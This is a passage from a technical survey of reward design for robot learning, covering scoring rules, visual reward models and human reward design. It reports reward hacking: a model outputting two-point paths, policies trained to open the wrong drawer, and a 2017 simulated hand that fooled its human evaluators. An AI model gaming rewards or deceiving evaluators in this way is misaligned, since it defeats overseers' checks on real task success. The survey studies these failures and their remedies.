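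One version of the model also outputs a depth, which turns the pixel into a position in space. A simulator then puts the object at that position and checks the result, and this check accounts for 0.9 of the reward.

### Matching the reward to the form of the answer

A model that handles many kinds of question needs many kinds of score. Tencent's Robotics X and HY Vision teams (2026), in *HY-Embodied-0.5*, choose the scoring rule by the form of the answer, and every score lies between 0 and 1:

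| Form of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Box around an object | Area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together |
| Point or set of points | Closeness to the reference points |
| Path | Similarity of the two curves, sometimes with a check on the end point |
| Multiple choice, yes or no, count | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 |
| Items in order | Partial credit for items in the right sequence |
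| Measurement, such as a distance | Falls smoothly as the relative error grows |
| Free text | A language model compares it with a reference answer |

Partial credit lets the training algorithm compare the answers in a group even when all of them are wrong. For example, if the correct box is 100 pixels square and the model draws it 50 pixels too far to the left, the overlap score is 0.33. A box 90 pixels off scores 0.05. An exact-match rule would give both boxes 0.

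The teams describe this mix of rewards as important for stable training. But in their analysis they tested the model's architecture and not its rewards, so the results don't show how much the mix contributed.

Partial credit for sequences can also reward padding if the model chooses how many steps to write. Suppose the reference plan has four steps: find the mug, pick it up, find the table, put it down. If the score is the number of these steps that appear in the right order, divided by four, then a twelve-step plan scores 1 as long as it includes all four in order. Extra guesses can raise this score but never lower it, so writing a long plan is the best strategy when the correct steps are uncertain. Dividing by the length of the longer plan reduces the padded plan's score to 0.33. *HY-Embodied-0.5* uses sequence scores for sorting and ordering, where the question presumably fixes the list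 of items and leaves less room for padding.

### The two-point path

Yuan and colleagues expected rewards for intermediate steps to encourage reward hacking, so they tied each reward to the final goal of its task, but their model still hacked the path reward.

In this task, the model lists the pixels an object should pass through, and the reward program compares them with a path taken from a video of the task. If the two lists have different lengths, the program first interpolates them to the same number of points. It then calculates the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance between matching points. The reward falls linearly from 1 to 0 as this error grows from a lower threshold to an upper one.

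The model quickly learned to output only two points, the start and the end. These are easy to predict, and the straight line between them earned a high reward, so the model stopped exploring other paths.

An example shows why a straight line scores so well. Suppose a mug has to move 150 pixels to its destination, and a box stands in between. The reference path goes up 100 pixels, across 150 and down 100, with eight points spaced 50 pixels apart. The table uses invented thresholds of 0 and 200 pixels, with Yuan and colleagues' weights of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for the path.

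| Path | Error in pixels | Reward | Reward if eight points are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight through the box, two points | 79 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Straight through the box, eight points | 79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Over the box, with the six middle points 100 pixels too high | 87 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Around the front of the box, as a mirror image of the reference | 150 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

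The straight path would hit the box, yet it earns a higher reward than either of the two imperfect paths that avoid the box. A model that predicts both end points correctly can earn more than the straight path only if its middle points are off by less than about 91 pixels. While the model is still learning, it earns more by leaving the middle points out.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. *HY-Embodied-0.5* uses several measures, including the Fréchet distance, which is the largest gap between two points as they move along their respective paths, each at whatever pace keeps that gap smallest. This distance is 100 pixels for the straight path and at least 125 for the path around the front, so the straight path still scores better, despite the collision.

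Yuan and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring exactly eight points and giving zero reward for any other number. On a separate test of paths, the model's error fell from 105.2 to 77.8, and a language model's rating of the paths rose from 5.6 to 7.3.

A straight line still earns as much under the rule, since eight points along it score the same as two did before. The rule probably works because it makes the model output middle points, which training can then improve. The exact reference path always earned the highest reward, but learning got stuck on the two-point path. The path around the front of the box still scores badly, and only because the person in the video went over the top.

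The reference paths contain errors too. Yuan and colleagues make each path with software that tracks three points on the object through a video, keeps the longest track and smooths it. They filter out bad tracks but acknowledge that the process introduces noise, so the reward sometimes teaches the model to reproduce a tracking error.

### From pixels to metres

Navigation models can point too. *ABot-N1* marks its next goal in the image, and a second, faster model drives the robot towards it. *GroundingVLN* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pixel goal to follow route instructions. Its model names the current part of the route, chooses to move, turn or stop, and marks a place on the floor. A conventional planner then uses depth readings to locate that place in three dimensions and drives the robot there.

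Distance in pixels is a poor guide to distance on the floor. Suppose a level camera is 1.2 m above the floor and has a focal length of 277 pixels. Moving a goal up the image by ten pixels shifts it 7 cm if it was 1.5 m away, but nearly 90 cm if it was 5 m away. Moving it ten pixels sideways can also shift it from a doorway to a wall.

Li, Han and colleagues therefore calculate a map that gives each part of the image a reward. They convert each pixel to a position in the building and score it as

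Q = 0.25 exp(−a² / 2(0.5κ)²) + 0.35 exp(−b² / 2(0.75)²) + 0.40 exp(−c² / 2κ²)

where a is the position's distance to the side of the reference route, b is how far ahead of or behind the target it is along the route, and c is its distance from the target itself, all in metres. The factor κ is 1 when the target is at least 2 m from the robot and shrinks to 0.33 for nearer targets, which makes the score stricter at close range.

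If the target is 3 m away along a straight route, a point exactly on the target scores 1. A point 1 m short scores 0.64, and a point 1 m to the side scores 0.63. A point on a wall or a sofa scores 0, however close it is to the target in the image.

Points less than 30 cm from the robot also score 0. Otherwise, a model that didn't know where to go could earn about 0.25 for a point on the route just by pointing at the robot's feet.

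Li, Han and colleagues tested the trained models by having them drive through unfamiliar simulated buildings:

| Training | Success rate | SPL × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.2% | 49.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal scored by pixel distance | 66.2% | 60.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal scored by the map | 69.9% | 64.1 |

The last two rows differ only in how the program scores the goal, so they give unusually direct evidence about a reward. The gain over imitation was 12.7 points with the map and 9.0 with pixel distance, so most of it did not depend on the map. Both versions also rewarded the model for choosing the right action, naming the right part of the route and marking landmarks correctly.

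The map tests executability without running anything. It uses depth images recorded along a reference route, so it can reject a goal inside a sofa but can't detect that the planner would get stuck on the way. The reward also compares the model's action with the recorded one. If the model turns left where the recording goes straight, it loses reward even if both routes lead to the goal.

The simulator supplied perfect depth readings in those tests. When Li, Han and colleagues added errors like those of a real depth camera, the success rate fell from 69.9% to 65.5%, a slightly larger change than the map had made.

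### Running the answer

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, carry out each answer in a simulator and reward what happens. They trained 3-billion-parameter models for two kinds of task. In household planning, the model chooses actions such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple". In arm control, it outputs positions for the gripper. The reward has three terms:

| Term | Household planning | Arm control |
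|---|---|---|
| Success | +4 | +3 |
| Subgoal, first time only | +1 for each condition met, such as a washed apple | +1 for each target object the gripper gets close to |
| Behaviour, every turn | −0.5 for an action that the simulator can't carry out | +0.5 if the model describes more than 75% of the objects correctly, −0.5 if fewer than 25% |

Running the plan in a simulator makes it harder to gain reward by padding the plan with pointless steps. If the simulator can't carry out a pointless step, the reward drops by 0.5, and repeating a subgoal adds nothing. A pointless step that the simulator can carry out, such as opening and closing a cupboard, only delays the remaining rewards.

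On types of planning task that the model hadn't trained on, success rose from 46% with the success term alone to 60% with the full reward. Adding only the subgoal term or only the behaviour term helped much less. In arm control, the full reward added just 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to task length, since arm episodes run for up to 15 turns and planning episodes for up to 30. This is plausible, but the two kinds of task also use different subgoal and behaviour terms, so length may not be the only cause.

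Even with dense rewards, reinforcement learning still needed a model that already had some skill. When Chen and colleagues started from the original vision-language model, without first training it on examples, the model scored 0 on every task.

For the behaviour term in arm control, the model has to describe the objects in front of it from left to right. The program compares the description with the simulator's own list and gives a bad description −0.5. A model that often gets this wrong could avoid the penalty by leaving the description out, so Chen and colleagues treat a missing or unreadable description as having no correct matches and give it the same −0.5.

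The same term brings back the loitering problem, because a good description earns a bonus on every turn until success ends the episode. With Chen and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a model that describes the scene correctly and completes the task on turn 5 earns 5.3 points from the success and behaviour terms. If it keeps describing the scene correctly for all 15 turns and never completes the task, it earns 7.0. Chen and colleagues write that success should be worth more than the other terms can total, but these values don't satisfy that rule. They don't report this behaviour, and reinforcement learning raised average success in arm control from 40.0% to 48.3%, so training didn't converge on loitering.

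### Scores on stored answers and success on robots

*HY-Embodied-0.5* reports an average score of 58.0% for its small model across 22 benchmarks of perception, spatial reasoning and planning. The researchers then built a robot controller on the small model's base version and tested it on three tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It succeeded in 85% of attempts at packing a plug, 80% at stacking tableware and 75% at hanging up a mug. The robot model π0.5 succeeded in 85%, 85% and 50%, respectively.

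These results provide little evidence about the rewards. Before the test, the teams trained the controller on 5,000 hours of manipulation recordings and 300 to 700 demonstrations of each task. Even the largest difference, 15 successes against 10 on the mug, could easily be due to chance.

*ABot-N1* provides better evidence that pointing can guide a robot. In benchmarks where the model must keep responding to what it sees as it moves, it reached 77.3% of named places such as shops. When given coordinates, it reached 95.4% of goals indoors and 92.9% outdoors. But these figures are for the whole system, including the second model that drives the robot, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward either.

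Yuan and colleagues tested several models both on stored answers and on robot arms. The models included RoboPoint, which marks points but not paths, and FSD, an earlier model from Yuan's group. The simulated arm attempted four tasks 24 times each, and the physical arm attempted eight tasks five or six times each.

| Model | Pointing to free space | Path error | Success, simulated arm | Success, physical arm |
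|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPoint | 46.0% | – | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| FSD | 45.8% | 78.3 | 40.6% | 25.0% |
| Embodied-R1 | 69.5% | 77.8 | 56.2% | 87.5% |

The model that did best against stored answers also did best on both arms, so the scores are somewhat informative, but any single score can mislead. RoboPoint and FSD were equally good at pointing to free space, yet FSD succeeded more than twice as often in simulation. FSD and Embodied-R1 had almost the same path error, but their success rates on the physical arm were 62.5 points apart. A low average path error doesn't help if the path starts at the wrong object. Yuan and colleagues found that FSD often failed when the instruction required some reasoning, such as finding the nearest object, and that it didn't point accurately enough to grasp difficult objects.

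To test whether the paths themselves are useful, Yuan and colleagues also trained a separate robot policy on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, with and without paths from Embodied-R1 as an extra input. The paths raised average success from 64.4% to 79.4%. On the long tasks, where the policy received a new path every 15 steps, success rose from 45.9% to 68.7%.

Some tasks depend on how hard the robot presses, which even a correct point or path doesn't specify. Yuan and colleagues therefore used a force-sensitive controller to wipe a blackboard. To press down on a bottle, they used Embodied-R1 to locate it and a separate policy, trained on 50 demonstrations, to control the force.

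## Rewards given by models that watch the robot

In a 2017 experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand by watching it and judging its behaviour, and the hand fooled them by moving between the camera and a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gives this as an example of a policy tricking its evaluators. *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that the people saw the scene from only one angle, so they couldn't distinguish a hand in front of the ball from a hand holding it. In this kind of training, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues set it up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the reward came from people's choices between pairs of short clips.

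In a simulator, a contact reading can show whether the mug is standing on the table, but no instrument on a physical robot measures this directly. Someone has to watch and label each attempt, or write a test that uses the available sensors, and such tests are often fragile. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of programs that check whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image.

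A *visual reward model* can provide the reward by scoring camera frames against the instruction. One model can score many tasks without new code for each. But the reward is not environment-grounded, and the policy can earn it by producing scenes that the model scores too highly.

### Scoring a video from 1 to 5

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built reward models that watch a whole episode and score the result. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 3 means the robot has made good progress but major requirements are unmet, and 5 means the robot has met every requirement.

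They chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained vision-language models to predict one of three things: success or failure, progress as a continuous number, or progress in five levels. Policies that learned from either kind of progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward. Policies that learned from predicted success or failure did much worse. One likely reason is that a small misjudgement changes a progress score only slightly but can change the predicted label from success to failure.

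Most recordings of real robots show successes, so they contain few failures to train a model on. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. When they trained their smaller model without these artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

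The RoboReward study tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, whose scores people had checked. The larger of the study's own models, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini came next with 0.69, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had 0.91, and the weakest model had 1.61. No model was best on every group of episodes. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all on one group (0.40) but an error of 1.49 on another.

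The researchers also used two of the models to train a physical arm, and compared them with a person who rewarded each success:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance could explain the gaps between the person and RoboReward 8B, but not the improvement from 5% to 50%.

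### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy can exploit a reward model even while its success rate rises. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14%. Most of the other attempts made little progress.

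The reward came from Robometer, a model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in *Robometer* (2026). It used eight frames of each attempt to estimate the probability that the robot had succeeded. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained copies of the same policy on true completion, which the simulator calculated as the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. They also tried RoboReward 8B. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and the table shows the changes in percentage points.

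| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise under true completion is within the margin of error. Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose in all five Robometer runs and in three more runs. Only the reward differed between Robometer and the control, so it caused the extra failures. The success rate improved by ten points, so an engineer who monitored only that would have missed them.

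Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, had the same problem. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures triggered this stopping test, but only 73% of successes did.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm and a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row of this table covers 120 trials:

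| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

### Why both outcomes grew

The mathematics of training with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started, explains these results. Let π₀(τ) be the starting policy's probability of producing the attempt τ, and r(τ) the reward for that attempt. Training looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. This requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to be the same for every attempt, and therefore

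π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

Attempts with higher scores become more common, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. If β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome that starts with share p₀ and has mean reward r̄_c then ends with a share of about

p₀ × (1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β)

where r̄ is the mean reward of all attempts. The outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if some other outcome has a higher one.

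On the drawer task, the starting policy's attempts had a mean Robometer score of 0.32. The last column below shows the result of the exponential formula with β = 0.5, using the group's mean score for every attempt in that group.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Share with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

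Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, while attempts that made no progress become less common. This can happen even if Robometer doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one. With true completion as the reward, opening the upper drawer earns little, so the same calculation predicts slightly fewer wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues did a more exact calculation with the individual scores, choosing β to match the measured increase in reward. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over all eight runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. An exact match would be surprising, because the formula can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, while training can also produce new behaviour.

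With a small β, the attempts with the highest scores dominate, and the success rate can fall. In a more restricted experiment, the policy learned only to choose among 24 fixed random noise patterns, each of which led to different movements. In one GRPO run with Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 test attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. With true completion as the reward, the policy succeeded 54 times and opened the wrong drawer once.

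### Predicting the failure before training

Luo and colleagues also made predictions, because an explanation found after the fact is weak evidence. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so the rule had to compare the scores for stacking the decoy with those for stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, so Luo and colleagues predicted trouble only when a near-red decoy was in that position.

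| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Decoy stacked, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

The predictions were correct for all three arrangements. In the last two, training with Robometer also raised success to 88% and 84%, so the same reward model can be harmful or useful depending on where the cubes are.

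The second row also shows how the rule can go wrong. The decoy's mean score was 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. Someone who used the drawer task's comparison here would have predicted more decoy stacks, but they disappeared. The engineer has to know which behaviours the policy can substitute for one another.

To make the check, an engineer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the outcomes they compete with, training is likely to make those failures more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Its predictions were right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

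On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts from video. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures had a mean Robometer score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. However, the check only covers failures that someone thought to label, and it would miss any kind of failure that the starting policy never produces.

### Accuracy and where the errors fall

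On the drawer task, if we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success the higher score about 85% of the time. This common measure of accuracy averages two very different results. Successes score higher than wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, which is little better than chance, but higher than other failures 91% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts are 17% of all failures, so the overall figure is 0.17 × 54 + 0.83 × 91, or about 85%.

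Robometer's scores apparently reflect the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and rescored the same videos, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average than the others (0.75 against 0.60).

These results seem to conflict with a finding in *RoboReward*. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on stored episodes, and used each to train policies. The more accurate versions tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that accuracy on stored episodes is a good predictor of how well reinforcement learning will work.

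Both findings can be true. The correlation compares models, from untrained to fully trained, by how well the resulting policies do the task. Robometer did well by that standard on the drawer task, since success rose, but the correlation doesn't show which failures became more common.

A reward model can also have a low average error and still badly misjudge one kind of failure. Suppose a model scores every drawer attempt perfectly, except that it gives wrong-drawer failures a 5 when they deserve a 1. These are 14% of attempts, so its average error is 0.14 × 4 = 0.56. That is lower than the error of any of the 22 models on the RoboReward benchmark, yet a robot trained with this model would be rewarded as much for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one. Average error is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models, but a low average error isn't enough to show that a model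 is safe to optimise.

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may still work poorly in new scenes. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward 8B as the reward for four simulated Meta-World tasks, the policies essentially never succeeded. The model had learned from videos of real robots, which look quite different from the simulation.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, a program copies the simulator's state, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed.

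This reduced the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training with the repaired reward increased success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. On the physical arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the original Robometer reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, there were no more decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

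A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, but in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair doesn't need anyone to label outcomes, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't be used when the robot trains in the real world. In these two tasks the simulator could also compute true success directly, so the repair would save more work across many tasks for which nobody has written a success predicate. If a home robot knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the program stands the vase up again before scoring the attempt, so the reward needs a separate penalty for the damage.

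### False successes and missed successes

Reward models, like success predicates, produce both false positives and false negatives. By Luo and colleagues' rule, false positives are usually worse. Suppose a model scores drawer attempts 1 or 0, and gives 0 to every failure and to half the successes. The mean score is then 0.5 for successes and 0.09 overall. Success is the only outcome that scores above the overall mean, so training still favours it, though more slowly. Now suppose the model gives 1 to every success but also to half the wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures then have a mean score of 0.5, above the overall mean of 0.24, so training makes them more common.

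Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, reached the same conclusion with a different theory and tested it in games. They started from a perfect reward for completing subgoals and made two flawed versions of it. One randomly withheld some of the rewards, and the other added false rewards of 0.1 in irrelevant situations. The false rewards reduced the final score more than the missing rewards did, even though each was a tenth the size of a true one.

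The experiments also included real reward models, which measured how closely the agent's behaviour matched an instruction. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, these models rewarded agents for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained with the models did worse than agents that received only the games' own rare rewards.

The proposed remedy, BiMI, gives a one-time reward of up to 1 when the similarity passes a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the model marks as completed suspiciously often. In a navigation game, BiMI raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5. In a survival game, the full method lowered the same agent's score from 9.4 to 8.0, because the agent had to repeat some actions, such as drinking, and BiMI reduced the reward for them.

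A yes-or-no signal worked well in these games, while progress scores worked better in *RoboReward*. Both results can hold because the rewards were given at different rates. An agent in these games could collect the older similarity rewards on many steps, whereas *RoboReward* gives one score at the end of an episode, so false rewards can't accumulate in the same way.

### Rewriting the instruction

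Gumbsch and colleagues saw the effect of false positives on a robot task called Assemble-Nut, in which a simulated arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. They used a vision-language model to check whether each attempt had succeeded. The model often labeled an attempt a success when the arm had only picked up the nut. The reward from the model increased during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs.

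Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before training starts. It cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, so that most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model sees the mistakes that the current instruction produces and proposes a new one, and the program keeps the new instruction if it scores better. The score is

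(share of unfinished clips correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips correctly accepted)

The weight is small because false positives do more harm than false negatives. But as a result, an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, while a perfect one scores only 1.01. Searches sometimes got stuck on instructions that reject everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches and kept the best result.

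On a can pick-and-place task, the new instruction reduced false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the model recognised only 68.8% of true successes, down from 100%. Policies trained with the new instruction still did better than those trained with the original one. On a task where a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot, the method did about as well as a hand-written success test.

Some of the best instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looked red to the model when it was beside the gripper. Such an instruction might stop working if the lighting or camera changed. The demonstrations show an expert doing the right task, so the unfinished clips contain no examples of a robot completing the wrong one. A false-positive rate of zero on these clips therefore doesn't rule out the wrong-drawer problem.

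### Same video, different wording

Rewriting the instruction can help only because these models are sensitive to wording, which is also a risk. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed a model one video with two versions of the same instruction. The model scored the video 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

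One benchmark contains 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their task descriptions that keep the original meaning. It measures how often the same recording gets a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another. When the rewording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% with RoboReward 8B. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones in the same family. RoboReward 8B has an advantage in this test because the recordings come from the same collections as its training data.

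Consistency mattered even when accuracy was equal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had an average error of 0.97. When Jeung and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 20 attempts, Gemini's picks had an average true score of 3.22, barely better than the 3.16 from choosing at random. Claude's picks averaged 3.98, and the best possible result was 4.56.

Reinforcement learning on a single task usually uses the same wording of the instruction throughout, so an unlucky wording would push every update in the same wrong direction rather than average out as noise. Averaging the scores over several rewordings reduced the problem but required more queries. Training a small model to give the same score for every version of an instruction reduced the share of recordings on which it contradicted itself from 20.0% to 5.7%, without requiring extra queries when the model was used.

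### Using judged progress as a first guess

A designer who can measure true success may still want a model's help with the steps that lead to it. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents VLLR, a method that trains a robot to find and fetch objects in simulated homes. A language model uses the instruction and a description of the whole home to divide the task into subgoals. A vision-language model then estimates the robot's progress from its camera images. VLLR uses these estimates only at the start of training.

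The reward is the increase in the highest progress estimate so far, which stops the robot from earning more by undoing and repeating a step. But one estimate that is too high can block later rewards. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot gets a large reward for the mistaken 0.9 and none for the estimates after it. A program therefore compares each estimate with its neighbours and discards isolated peaks.

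For the first 200,000 steps, this reward trains only PPO's value function. The policy then trains for up to 50 million steps without the vision-language model. It gets 10 points for true success, as measured by the simulator, plus a small reward for self-certainty, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. If the vision-language model misjudges progress, the value function starts with poor estimates, much as it would with a badly chosen potential, but the reward for true success can correct them later.

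The table compares VLLR with FLaRe, the success-only method that also served as a baseline for SafeVLA:

| Task | FLaRe | VLLR |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Pick up a visible object | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Find something with a given use, such as a seat | 79.7% | 90.1% |

On the find-and-pick-up task, judged progress alone raised the success rate to 68.0% and self-certainty alone raised it to 69.2%. Judged progress mainly helped robots complete tasks in fewer steps.

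The self-certainty reward needs care because a policy can be certain and wrong. If the policy gives one of the robot's 20 possible actions a probability of 81% and each of the others 1%, the robot receives 0.14 points per step under the published formula and weight. Ignoring discounting, 72 such steps earn as much as completing the task. Yong and colleagues report that training collapsed when they made the weight too large. At the weight they chose, success increased on every task, so the robots didn't learn to delay finishing.

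## Reward code written by people and by language models

Designers rarely get a reward right the first time. They write one, train a policy with it, look at what the policy does, change the reward and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this loop *iterative reward design*. People used to do all of it by hand, but in many recent systems a language model writes and revises the reward code, while a program trains and scores the policies.

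The loop is an attempt to solve the *reward design problem*, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formulated in 2009. Let A(R) be the policy that a given training method produces with reward R, and let F be the evaluation metric, which this literature calls the *fitness*. The designer looks for

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

where E averages over the luck of training. Because F scores the policy and not the reward, the best R can be something nobody wants for its own sake, such as closeness of the gripper to a mug, if it trains a robot that picks up mugs. The answer also depends on the training method. A success-only reward can match F exactly and still be useless if the method never finds a first success.

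### What experts do by hand

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight publications whose authors described their reward design process had also used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers it examined fully reported the reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step.

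Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. All had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had one hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step, and it scores a point for each step, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

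The experts could have used the score itself as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% added some shaping. Each reward consisted of four numbers. The optimal policy was still correct for 83% of the final rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1), being both is worst (−1), and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger (0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only). This is a sensible ranking of situations, but when it is used as a reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to it has about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and then receives −1 for every step it is both hungry and thirsty. Most participants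 (83%) chose rewards by ranking situations, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Because of the same oversight, several of the robot rewards described earlier let a robot collect more reward by loitering.

The participants also *overfitted* their rewards, tuning them to one training set-up at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and chosen one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. One person discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over 5,000 training episodes with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000. The submitted reward may have worked well with that person's own settings, but it would work poorly for someone who reused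 it with DDQN.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained with them. When the discount factor was changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was nearly unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. For 107 rewards written by participants, the correlation between the rankings under PPO and DDQN was −0.04. These results come from one small grid environment, so they don't show how large the effect is for robots, although Meta-World's two sets of rewards also favoured different training methods.

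### One round of Eureka

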